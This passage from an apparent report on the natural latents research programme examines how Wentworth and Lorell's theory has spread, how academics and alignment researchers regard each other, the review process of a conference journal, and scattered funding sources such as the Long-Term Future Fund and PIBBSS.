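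The survey's list of eight outputs is a misleading guide to how far the theory has spread, because it includes research on similar questions as well as research that uses Wentworth's ideas. One output is Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, two are about condensation and one is about factored spaces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is also listed but does not cite Wentworth. Another listed paper, on representational alignment, has 33 authors, several times the survey's estimate of the size of the whole field.

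Academic machine learning has influenced work on natural latents more than the reverse, by supplying evidence of convergence that Wentworth and Lorell cite. Cifuentes's work on transducers is close to their question about two models that make similar predictions, but uses different mathematics. There is no clear example yet of an academic machine-learning paper applying a natural latent theorem to a trained network.

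One reason may be where the work appears. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent known results, while some alignment researchers think academia is slow and avoids the hard problems. Both complaints have some basis here. Several ingredients of the natural latent theorems date from the 1970s, but volunteers found the error in the resampling lemma within months.

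The two editors started a conference journal to bridge this gap. Its first issue had nine papers and came out more than eight months after the 2024 conference. The editors had assigned reviews to contributors at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, connected with ODYSSEY, they planned to finish reviews within two months, pay about $200 for each useful review, and have a reviewer write a second abstract for every accepted paper.

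Funding is harder to trace than staffing, because the survey does not list funders. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Wentworth's 2020 posts, and Wentworth and Lorell offered their own $500 prizes for proofs. Gillen and Chiang wrote their comparison during a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organizations that support alignment research. These individual grants and projects don't give a total budget for the field.
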